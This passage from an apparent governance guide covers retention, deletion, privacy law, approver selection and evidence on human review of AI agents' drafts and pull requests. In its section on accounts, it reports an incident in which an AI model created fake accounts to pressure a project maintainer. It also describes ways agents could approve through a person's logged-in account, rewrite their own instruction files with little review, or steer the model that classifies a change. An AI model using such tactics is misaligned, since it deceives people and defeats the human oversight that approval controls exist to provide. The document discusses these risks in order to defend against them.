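| Expired | 7 days | Nobody relied on it, and a week lets the requester notice and ask for a new one |
| Replaced | As long as the version that replaced it | A reviewer may need to compare the two |

The sent email needs a longer retention period because it is evidence of what the shop told the customer. In England, most contract claims expire after six years, so the shop could justify keeping emails about refunds for that long. An email giving a delivery date has little value as evidence once the parcel has arrived.

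A thirty-day retention period may be too short for a fault that takes months to appear. The shop can then keep the drafts connected to that fault, with a named owner and an end date, instead of extending the period for everyone. It can also keep invented examples that reproduce the error.

The longer rejected drafts are kept, the more a breach can expose. If reviewers reject 60 emails a day, a 30-day retention period leaves 1,800 in the store at any time. Digi's retention period of a year and a half would leave about 33,000.

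A draft may be due for deletion while the shop is still answering someone's request to see their data. The safest course is to delay the deletion until the shop has replied, because in Britain it is a criminal offence to destroy data in order to keep them from someone entitled to see them.

### Deleting the text but keeping proof of approval

An auditor may ask years later whether anyone approved a particular refund email. The shop can answer without keeping the email's text if it keeps a short record of the draft's number, the approver, the times of approval and release, the draft's digest at each of those times, and the version of the approval rules then in force. If the two digests match, the shop sent what the approver had approved.

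An ordinary digest can still reveal a short, predictable message. Suppose the shop's refund emails differ only in the customer's name and the amount. With 50,000 customers and 20,000 possible amounts, there are a billion possible emails. A computer that tests ten million a second would find the one that matches the digest in less than two minutes.

The remedy is to add a long random number to the text before computing the digest, and to store that number with the text. Deletion then works as follows:

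1. The store confirms that no legal hold applies to the draft.
2. It deletes the text, the attachments, the random number and the details in the source record.
3. It keeps the digest and the approval record, and adds the date of deletion and the rule that required it.
4. It sends the deletion to the other systems that hold copies, and records which of them confirmed it.

Nobody can now recover the email by guessing, but the digests from approval and release still match. For a released email, the shop should keep a copy of the random number with the sent message in the customer's file, so that it can prove which version it approved if the customer later produces a different one.

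Backups are harder to edit, so the shop can encrypt each draft with a separate key and destroy that key when the draft is due for deletion. This makes the backed-up copies unreadable, but only if the keys are not in the same backups.

The remaining record still names the approver, and a case number would link it to the customer, so it needs a deletion date too. For released emails, the record can be deleted at the same time as the sent message. For rejected and expired drafts, keeping the record for a year without the case number is probably enough to see how often reviewers reject the agent's work.

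### When the shop must keep a draft

Litigation can require an organisation to keep drafts that it would otherwise have to delete. English court rules require lawyers to tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, including electronic documents due for deletion under a retention policy. In US federal courts, a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence can face sanctions. Courts can impose the most severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the material.

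If the customer who paid twice threatens to sue, the rejected drafts of the reply may be relevant because they show what the shop knew. The shop should place a hold on those drafts to suspend their deletion, and record the reason, the person responsible and a date for reviewing the hold. A hold on the entire draft store would be easier to set up but would keep thousands of other customers' data without a reason.

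The GDPR's exception for legal claims allows the shop to refuse erasure, and Article 18 lets a customer have her data stored but not otherwise used. But the regulation's "legal obligation" basis covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a European shop facing a US lawsuit would normally have to rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against the customer's.

Public bodies must also keep records of their decisions. Under the US federal rule on working files (36 CFR 1222.12), an agency must keep a preliminary draft as a record if the draft meets two conditions. Someone other than its creator must have received it for an official purpose, such as approval or comment. It must also contain unique information, such as substantive comments, that helps explain the agency's decisions or actions.

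Staging usually meets the first condition, because its purpose is to send drafts for approval. Whether a draft must be kept therefore depends mostly on the second. Suppose an agency's agent drafts a letter refusing a grant. If an official approves it unchanged, the draft adds nothing to the final letter. If the official rejects it with the comment "we stopped applying this rule in March", the draft and comment help explain how the agency reached its decision, and the agency must keep them. Deleting that draft automatically after 30 days would be unlawful, so a public body has to check for substantive comments before it deletes any draft.

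### Outside providers and impact assessments

A company that handles drafts only on the shop's behalf, such as a model provider or the host of the review queue, is a "processor". Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on documented instructions, keeps the data secure and confidential, helps the shop respond to customers' requests, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The processor also needs the shop's authorisation before passing the data to another processor.

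The shop's instructions should specify how many days the provider may keep each prompt and output, because the clause on deletion at the end of the service may not take effect for years. The instructions should also specify whether the provider may use drafts to improve its own models. A provider that does so for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and both companies then need a lawful basis for sharing the data. If the provider is outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply.

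Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. EU regulators list nine warning signs and suggest that processing with two of them usually requires an assessment. An agent that combines orders, payments and fraud notes shows at least two, since it matches separate data sets and uses new technology. The agent that rewords help pages probably needs no assessment.

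The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For staged drafts, it should trace one email through every place a copy may survive. A review queue reduces the risk of sending a false accusation but adds the risk that colleagues will read the accusation, so the shop should assess both. The Omnibus would replace the national lists of processing that requires an assessment with a common EU list.

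### A breach that exposes only drafts

The GDPR's definition of a breach covers unauthorised access to stored data, so it applies to the drafts even though the live database was untouched and nobody sent the emails. The shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

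If a colleague without access to payment records opens one draft by mistake, closes it and reports the mistake, the shop should record this but probably does not have to notify anyone. If a faulty link made all 1,800 rejected emails public, the shop would have to notify the regulator and probably also warn any customer whom a draft accused of fraud. Rejected drafts can do more harm than the records they draw on because some of their accusations are false.

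Source records show whose data each draft contained. Without them, staff might have to read 1,800 emails within three days to find out. Processors must report breaches to the shop without undue delay, and a contract can set a fixed limit, such as 24 hours.

Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the 72-hour limit still applied in November and that the Council of the EU wants to extend it to 96 hours. The Council's June draft would also require notification only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk. If that becomes law, some leaks of drafts that the shop must report today, such as a batch of ordinary delivery emails sent to the wrong company, could stay in its internal record.

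## Deciding who may approve a draft

Once the shop has settled who may read a draft, it has to decide who may approve it. Separation of duties rules out the requester as the sole approver, even though they are the obvious choice because they know what the agent was meant to do. The agent works on the requester's instructions, so a requester who approves alone both makes the change and releases it.

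Requiring someone other than the requester to approve a draft guards against mistakes and abuse. A requester who reads the agent's code carefully will catch some mistakes, but will rarely catch one in the request itself. If an employee wrongly believes that invoices should round each line instead of the total, the agent's code will do what the employee asked and will look correct to them. Careful reading also doesn't prevent abuse, because an employee who wants to send refunds to a friend can ask for the drafts and approve every one.

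### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. Its coding agent, Copilot, opens pull requests under its own account, so this rule alone would let the person who requested the work approve it. However, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the number the repository requires, and another reviewer has to approve it.

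The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. If a team uses a different agent, GitHub may not be able to identify the requester. The team can check by having a requester approve a harmless pull request and seeing whether the merge button unlocks.

GitHub also holds back the automated workflows, such as tests, that normally start when somebody pushes code. These workflows can have access to passwords and tokens, so by default they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". Clicking this does not approve the merge. GitHub advises that person to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully.

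In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that skips this wait. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the wait delays the test results that show whether Copilot's work is any good. The setting is reasonable if the workflows hold no live credentials. Some maintainers have automated the approval click instead. ezyang (2026), in *mergedog*, describes a small program for PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, that approves workflow runs on a person's behalf, but only for trusted commits. A person still gives the merge command.

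A larger change came in September 2026, when GitHub let Copilot's approval count towards merging a pull request. A year earlier, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* had argued that developers would always make the final decision to merge. The option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators can allow it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Where the option is off, Copilot still assesses whether a pull request is ready, but its assessment doesn't count towards the merge.

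A person may still merge the change, but that person can be its author. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot's counts, a developer could have an agent write a change under the developer's own account, get Copilot's approval, and merge it without a second person seeing it. A team that lets Copilot's approval count should limit this to file paths where that outcome is acceptable, such as help pages.

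### Competence, authority, independence and access

An approver has to understand the draft well enough to find its faults. PyTorch (2026) applies this to its build system by requiring a new maintainer to have made at least six commits to the relevant code, including one in the last six months. The recent commit matters because knowledge of a system goes out of date. The existing maintainers then have at least two business days to object.

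An approver needs the authority to accept a draft's consequences for the shop, as well as an understanding of the draft. An engineer who knows the refund code well may have no right to give away $500. The approver must also be independent, which rules out the requester and anyone else who steered the agent. An approver who works for the requester is only weakly independent, because most people are reluctant to reject their manager's idea. The approver also needs access to the data in the draft, or at least to a version that shows what they have to judge.

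| Draft | Who knows enough | Who has authority | Who is too close | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding fix in the invoicing code | An engineer who recently worked on invoicing | The code's owner, with finance agreeing to the rounding rule | The engineer who asked for the fix | The code and the results of a test on masked invoices |
| Reply to the customer who paid twice | Someone who knows the refund rules | Someone allowed to grant a refund of that size | The requester, if the email promises money | Orders, payments and any fraud notes the agent read |
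| Firewall rule for a new service | A network engineer | The person responsible for the network | The developer who wants the service opened | The planned change, which may contain passwords |

These requirements can leave very few eligible approvers. Five employees could read every source behind the refund reply. If one of them is the requester and two others can't grant refunds, only two can approve the reply, and refunds stop when one is on holiday while the other is ill.

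If an email will be sent in Anna's name, Anna has to consent to it, whoever requested it, because the customer will treat it as her word. If Anna also requested it, her approval is enough for a message she could have written and sent herself, such as one confirming a delivery date. When the email promises a refund, Anna can approve the wording while a colleague approves the refund. If Anna isn't allowed to see the fraud notes, the shop should not send a reply based on them in her name. It could sign the reply "Customer support" instead, but someone with access to the notes must still approve it.

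If a team has only one developer, a rule that another reviewer must approve Copilot's work would block all of its pull requests. The developer could drop the rule or let an AI reviewer satisfy it, but neither provides review by an independent person. It is worth paying an outside developer to read the few changes that could do serious harm. A colleague who can't read code can still help. For example, someone in finance could compare twenty invoices from before and after the rounding fix and notice a wrong total. For everything else, the developer can use an AI reviewer and reread the change the next morning. The developer should not approve from a second account, because the record would then falsely show that a second person was involved.

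### Code owners and second approvers

On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. A repository can require an owner to approve any change to their part. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two more settings. One cancels an approval if the proposed changes are altered afterwards. The other requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push, so that a reviewer can't add code to a pull request and then be the only one to approve it.

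Agents make that second setting easier to get around. A reviewer who comments asking Copilot to rewrite a function hasn't pushed anything, but is now one of the people who requested the change. This hardly matters for a renamed variable, but a different reviewer should approve a substantial rewrite.

Anthropic warns customers that requiring a number of approvals does not by itself ensure separation of duties, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. It advises companies to give every path an owner, make sure the owners are people, and turn off the privileges that let some accounts bypass the rules. By contrast, the vendor Atmos Pro (2026), whose bot approves infrastructure changes automatically, tells customers to add the bot to CODEOWNERS so that its approval counts. GitHub requires approval from only one of a path's owners, so a bot on the list can meet the requirement without approval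 from any of the people on it.

High-risk drafts may deserve two approvers. In the earlier break-even example, one reviewer caught half of the harmful drafts, and the review paid for itself when a harmful draft would cost $15,000. A second reviewer who works independently and catches half of the remaining harmful drafts prevents half as much harm, so the second review breaks even at $30,000. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only a quarter of the remaining harmful drafts, the second review breaks even at $60,000. Giving the reviewers different tasks, such as checking the invoicing code and checking the resulting invoices, helps keep their work independent. Two approvers also make it harder for one dishonest employee, or someone using one stolen account, to release a payment, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

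The shop should check whether its tools count the author as one of the two approvers. GitHub doesn't count the author. Anthropic's Claude Approvals, described below, can, so the same two-approval rule can mean that one fewer person reads the draft.

### Absence, delegation and emergencies

If an owner is on holiday, a strict ownership rule blocks every change to their code. In its plans for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) proposes a waiting period. A change needs the owner's endorsement to merge, but after a set time, an ordinary review by someone else is enough. This gives the owner a chance to object without letting their absence block everyone. The shop could allow two working days for the invoicing code, and none for the firewall, where somebody should always be on call.

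An approver who will be away can also name a deputy, who has to meet the same requirements as the approver. The shop should record which drafts the delegation covers and when it ends. A deputy shouldn't be able to appoint another deputy, because it would soon be unclear who is responsible. Asking an AI assistant to work through the queue and click "approve" isn't delegation, because the record would name a person who hadn't read the drafts.

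Emergencies need a faster route. If an attacker is in the shop's network at 3 a.m., the engineer on call may have to release a firewall change alone. A workable procedure looks like this:

1. A person on a short list declares the emergency and gives a reason. An agent can propose this but can't do it.
2. That person releases the draft, and the system immediately notifies the owner and a manager.
3. The emergency permission expires after an hour or two.
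4. By the end of the next working day, someone who could have approved the draft normally reviews it. They approve it or have it reversed.

Review after release suits changes the shop can reverse. It does little for emails, which can't be unsent, and few emails are urgent enough to need it. The shop should count its emergency releases. If one release in ten uses this route, either normal approval is too slow or people are using the emergency route to avoid it.

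### Should an AI system be an approver?

PyTorch and Anthropic both let an AI reviewer approve some changes, in different ways. PyTorch uses GreenLight, an open-source relative of Meta's RADAR, which Adams and colleagues described. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers. PyTorch's May plan limited the tool to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. The stated aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

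That restriction is an important safeguard. PyTorch also expects people who use AI in place of hand-written code to read every line and take responsibility for it. If they do, a competent person has already checked the agent's work, and the AI approver replaces only the colleague who would otherwise have reviewed it. An outside contributor who submitted identical code would still need a human reviewer.

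Anthropic's *Claude Ship* describes the three agents that the company launched under that name on 23 November 2026. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward fixes the bugs and any failing tests, but Anthropic designed it to leave approving and merging to others. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the customer writes and can approve changes where the policy allows.

The policy is a file in the repository. For each part of the code, it sets how many people have to approve, which Anthropic calls "seats", and whether Claude may approve as well. Claude Approvals reads the file from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for itself, and the strictest applicable rule wins. But Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* openly lists ways in which a change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it:

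- The author can fill a seat, so a policy with one seat requires nobody else.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
- Permission for Claude to approve does not start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.
- The check blocks a merge only if the customer makes it a required check in GitHub.

In *Claude Approvals*, the developer Daine Mawer (2026) likes the design but not the permissive policy that Anthropic offers as a starting point. Under that policy, Mawer notes, the author and a passing Claude review are enough to merge almost anything. Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to a short list of files, such as CODEOWNERS and the policy itself, but the list omits agents' instruction files and the GitHub workflows folder. An agent could therefore rewrite its own instructions in a pull request that only the person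 who requested it sees.

Anthropic also warns that an author's text can steer the model that classifies a change. Mawer's remedy is to let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. Adding the security team by mistake takes the shop a few minutes, whereas wrongly rating a change "routine" can let a dangerous one through. Vercel accepted part of this reasoning and tuned its classifier to prefer false alarms, but a low rating still removes the reviewer. Mawer's rule is safer, but it lets the shop skip human review only where fixed facts, such as the file path, show that a change is harmless.

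The deeper objection is that the same model may write a change, review it and approve it. Anthropic's own example, described in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), comes close. A product manager asked about some misleading documentation, a Claude agent wrote the fix, Code Review found nothing to block it and Claude Approvals passed it. A human documentation reviewer also signed off, but a second person would not have been required if the change had a human author and its path had only one approval seat.

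A model that misunderstands tax rounding may write a mistake and then accept it in review, so the reviewer needs to be tested on the mistakes this particular writer makes. In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 drafts are harmful. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of other people's bugs, the shop might expect it to let 8 of those drafts through. But if it misses 60% of the mistakes its own model tends to make, it would let 24 through, so a test on other people's bugs could be badly misleading. The shop can run a better test by giving the AI reviewer old drafts from the shop's own agent that people rejected, and counting how many it would have approved.

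One reply from supporters of AI approvers is to separate the contexts, meaning the text each agent works from. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that a second agent on Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews each change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in the pull request in parallel, and others vote on what they find. Stark reports that Ona's AI reviewer also works in an isolated environment. A fresh context keeps the reviewer from inheriting the writer's justification for a bad idea, but it doesn't correct a false belief that both agents learned in training. A model from another company is more likely to disagree, though it may have learned from much the same data.

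Another response is to narrow the reviewer's job. PyTorch plans an AI checker that works through a defined list of questions, such as whether a change adds a new public function. PyTorch does not call this code review, because the checker isn't meant to replace a person. Specific factual questions leave less room for a shared misjudgement than "Is this change safe?", but they don't cover whether the change was a good idea.

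People can also check the AI approver's decisions. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval*, a consultancy's guidance, recommends comparing its risk ratings with human reviews every month and naming a human owner for every change an agent writes. Anthropic suggests starting in "observe mode", in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, until its decisions match those of the team's reviewers. That standard can be easy to meet, because if people approve 95% of changes, a program that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time. It is more important to compare decisions on the 5% of changes that people don't approve.

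The early results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Wang reports that from June to September 2026 the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes than before. The team had also invested in gradual releases and quick rollbacks, so these figures don't show how much the AI reviewers contributed. Some paths always need a person, but the team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and it accepts that most of its work will therefore have no independent human reader.

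For the shop, that tradeoff makes sense for low-risk changes, where the main danger is an honest mistake. It makes much less sense when the requester could profit from the change, and a second person needs to review those drafts. An AI approver might notice a suspicious refund, but the requester can also write the explanation that the approver reads.

### What compliance standards require

A company that wants AI approvers needs to know whether its compliance obligations require a human peer reviewer. Four widely used standards differ on this. SOC 2 is an auditing framework for service companies, PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls, and SLSA is a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering.

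| Standard | What must happen to a change | Does it require a human peer reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | The company authorises, tests and approves it | No, not explicitly |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | The company reviews custom software for vulnerabilities before release, and authorised parties approve the change | Only if the company relies on manual code review |
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | The organisation reviews the changes it has chosen to control and approves or rejects them | Only under optional two-person controls |
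| SLSA 1.2, source level 4 | Two trusted persons agree to any change to a protected branch | Yes |

The basic text of SOC 2, PCI DSS and NIST SP 800-53 doesn't require human peer review, but SLSA's highest source level does. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an agent submits the change under its own account, two people have to review it, and the person who requested it could be one of them. Lower SLSA levels don't include this requirement.

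When a company uses manual review to satisfy PCI DSS, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know secure coding, and management has to approve the result. PCI DSS also applies its approval process to firewall changes, so a company that handles card data can't treat them as routine. NIST SP 800-53 requires organisations that follow its moderate or high baseline to identify which duties different people must hold, but leaves the choice of duties to them. SOC 2's guidance recommends separating incompatible duties and accepts other safeguards where that isn't practical, which helps teams with only one developer.

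SOC 2 auditors also test the controls that a company has described. If the shop's policy requires a colleague to approve every change, an AI approval violates that policy, even though SOC 2 would have allowed a different policy. The shop should rewrite the policy and show it to the auditor before changing the process.

In describing Ona's process, Stark treats the human click on the merge button as the approval that a SOC 2 auditor can trace. But Stark also explains that engineers now merge at once because the change is still fresh in their minds, which suggests that the person who clicks is usually the author. The click then shows who took responsibility but doesn't separate the duty of writing a change from the duty of approving it. Ona's control over its own rules is more convincing, because its head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria, the AI reviewer's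 instructions or the AI model used.

### Accounts that the agent cannot control

All these rules assume that an approval comes from the person it names. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which an AI model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Fake accounts can do harm even without approval rights, because a maintainer may give in when several apparent strangers ask for a change. Reviewers of public projects should judge a change on its merits, regardless of how many accounts support it.

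To keep such accounts from ever counting as approvers, the shop should take its list of approvers from the staff directory. An agent's credentials should not allow it to create accounts, add people to groups or edit the list. The release service should accept approvals only from an authenticated account on that list. The word "approved" in a chat channel is not enough if agents can post there.

An agent may also be able to approve a draft through a real approver's account, because many people now run agents on the same computer, and sometimes in the same browser, where they are logged in to the review system. For high-risk drafts, the shop can require the approver to touch a physical security key each time, which software alone can't do. It should also require the key for changes to the list of approvers, since an agent could otherwise add an account it controls.

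## Making the review find errors

A competent and independent approver protects the shop only if they read the draft and notice what is wrong with it. GitHub's public records give a rough idea of how often people look at agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents opened, mostly in 2025, in repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, AI reviewers alone commented on 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing 15.9%.

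In repositories where the dataset held both kinds of pull request, people took part in nearly the same share of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining repositories, they took part in about 10% of the agents'. The low overall figure for agents therefore reflects those projects' habits at least as much as anything about agents.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix the failing test", compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Writing such an instruction is directing the work, which is different from judging it. The remaining comments include brief ones such as "LGTM" (looks good to me). However, comments don't show silent reading, so a maintainer who studies a change for an hour and merges it without commenting looks the same in the data as one who never opened it.

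Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a more worrying result in an expanded version of the same dataset. Of the merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help, 79% had no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. The gap was widest, at 87% against 23%, for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code.

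The two studies probably differ because Gao and colleagues ignored comments by the person who opened the pull request, and Duma and colleagues describe no such exclusion. A developer who steers an agent through their own pull request may therefore count as human participation in the Duma study but not in the Gao study. The stricter count is more useful to the shop, since a requester's comments aren't an independent review. But when an agent opens a pull request under its own account, even the stricter count includes the requester's comments, which may be why only 1.3% of those pull requests lacked human feedback. Gao and colleagues suspect that people give agents the easier tasks, which need less review, but they didn't test this.

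### What happens to the pull requests

Merge and rejection rates are weak evidence of how well anyone reviewed the work. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because a test failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were duplicates, had been overtaken by other work or were closed for similar reasons, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

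Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and correction. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 7.7% the reviewer made the corrections. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues think this difference partly reflects the projects where each agent works.

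Merging a change untouched is fine if the change is sound. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tested this by searching the 30 days after each merged pull request for a fix that edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether the fix corrected something the first change had introduced, and compared the model's judgements with people's.

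Of 4,505 agent merges, 4.5% needed such a fix. Over a shared period, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed one, a difference of roughly one extra fix for every 75 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week. The method misses faults that are slow to appear and repairs made in other files. It also covers only agents from 2025 or earlier, so today's rate could be quite different.

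### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the shop has ten reviewers who each do eight careful reviews a day, and its agents produce 120 drafts a day that need review. The reviewers finish 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 800 drafts after 20 working days. A new draft then waits ten working days, so a refund email that expires tomorrow will expire before anyone reviews it.

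Rejected drafts make this worse because agents revise and resubmit many of them. If a fifth of reviewed drafts come back, the 80 daily reviews lead to 16 resubmissions, and the backlog grows by 56 drafts a day. The shop would need fifteen reviewers to keep up without resubmissions and nineteen with them.

Reviewers under pressure may clear the queue by reading faster. Suppose 0.4% of drafts are harmful, a careful reviewer catches half of those, and the catch rate is proportional to the time spent on each draft. In a year of 250 working days, the agents produce 30,000 drafts, of which 120 are harmful. If the ten reviewers skim everything, they catch a third of the harmful drafts and release 80. If they instead read the riskiest 80 drafts each day carefully and release the other 40 unread, the result depends on how well the drafts are sorted by risk. If the unread third contains a tenth of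 the harmful drafts, 66 get through. If the sorting is no better than chance, the unread third contains a third of the harmful drafts and 80 get through, the same number as with skimming.

Real companies show both slower and lighter reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using differences in when they adopted them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and each review drew more comments. The working paper's November revision covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026).

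*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the revised results. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, which the economists call borderline. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected reviewers to start approving without reading, but withdrew that claim because the typical firm seemed to respond by "reading harder". That is a fair reading of the extra comments, although firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and the paper has no data on outages.

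Hiring more reviewers may not remove the bottleneck quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so new reviewers have to learn the system before they are much help.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite response among 802 developers at a single software company, whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months, the company had nearly doubled them. Each reviewer's load also doubled, AI reviewers came to cover more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved without commenting. A target that counts merges rewards quick approval, which may explain the difference from Chen and Stratton's firms.

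He and colleagues found that the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. This is reassuring about the average change, but with twice as many changes, a flat rate means customers and support staff have to deal with about twice as many faulty ones.

Vendors report much larger effects. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As teams used more AI, median review duration rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that such companies have an interest in the results. The increase in duration is about eight times the rise in Chen and Stratton's revised paper, so the shop should not base its plans on the Faros figure.

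*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the impressions of 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed by LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. While 38% said review had slowed, 25% said it had sped up.

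### Approving without understanding

In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Teams can therefore require review of all AI-generated code and still approve much of it on trust.

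Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. If 0.4% of drafts are harmful, a reviewer who reads eight a day sees a harmful one about once every 31 working days. Nearly every approval turns out fine whether or not the reviewer paid attention, so the reviewer gradually concludes from experience that attention isn't needed.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits this explanation. But they were judging single steps in the middle of a task, and people may read a finished draft more carefully.

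Better agents and better automated checks will make harmful drafts rarer still. If an AI reviewer removes 60% of them first, the person sees one every 78 working days. The shop would be safer overall, but the person's own catch rate could fall without anyone noticing.

### What to show the reviewer

Only 18% of the survey's respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what a change could affect. The shop can put that context on the review screen for each of its three drafts.

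| What the reviewer sees | Rounding fix in the invoicing code | Reply to the customer who paid twice | Firewall rule for a new service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The requester's own words: "Totals are sometimes a cent out" | The customer's email, unedited | Which service needs access, from where and until when |
| Difference from the current state | The changed lines and the function around them | What the email promises beyond refunds already made | Rules added, changed and removed, in order |
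| Sources | The rounding rule that finance uses | Both payments, the order and the refund policy | The list of servers behind the rule |
| Test results | How many past invoices change, and by how much; any skipped tests | Whether the recipient and amount match the payment record | Last week's connections it would block, and new ones it would allow |
| What release will do | Deploy tonight; invoices already sent stay wrong | Send one email at once; the refund itself needs a separate step | Change one server, then the other nineteen |

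The last row prevents a common misunderstanding. A reviewer who thinks that sending the email also issues the refund may approve the email and leave the customer waiting for money that nobody has sent.

The draft store and the test system should fill in as much of this as they can. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research that found agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes, and an approver who relies on the agent's summary would approve the description instead of the change. The agent's explanation is still useful, but the screen should label it as the agent's and place it below the facts.

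Asking the reviewer a specific question may also help. Duma and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests that stated what feedback the author wanted drew more engagement from reviewers. For example, asking "Should we round each line or only the total?" directs the reviewer to the decision that matters most. The question should come from the requester or the shop's rules, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may ask about the wrong thing.

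### Remedies with measured results

Adding an AI review before the human one has the most published data supporting it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using its own Code Review agents. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem themselves.

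The rise from 16% to 54% measures comments, many of which the AI reviewer presumably wrote. It does not show whether fewer bugs reached customers or whether people now read more carefully. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure leaves out the bugs that the system missed, and probably also some wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

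A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. If the same 0.4% of drafts are harmful and reviewers catch half of them, a $20 review pays for itself when a harmful draft would cost at least $10,000. The shop should measure the catch rate on its own code before relying on that number.

Other AI reviewers have done less well. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had. In about 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious problem.

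Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure the noise in pull requests that merged, so their data can't establish their conclusion that noise contributes substantially to abandonment. A project may also leave a pull request to its AI reviewer because nobody wants the change, which could itself explain the abandonment. Still, an important comment is easy to miss among twenty trivial ones, so the shop should have its AI reviewer put serious problems first and leave out style comments.

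The AI reviewer should review the draft before the person does, so that the agent can correct plain mistakes and the person receives a cleaner draft with a short list of open concerns. But the person may check only what is on the list. For high-risk drafts, the organization can hide the AI's comments until the person has recorded their own view, which takes a little time but keeps the two reviews separate.

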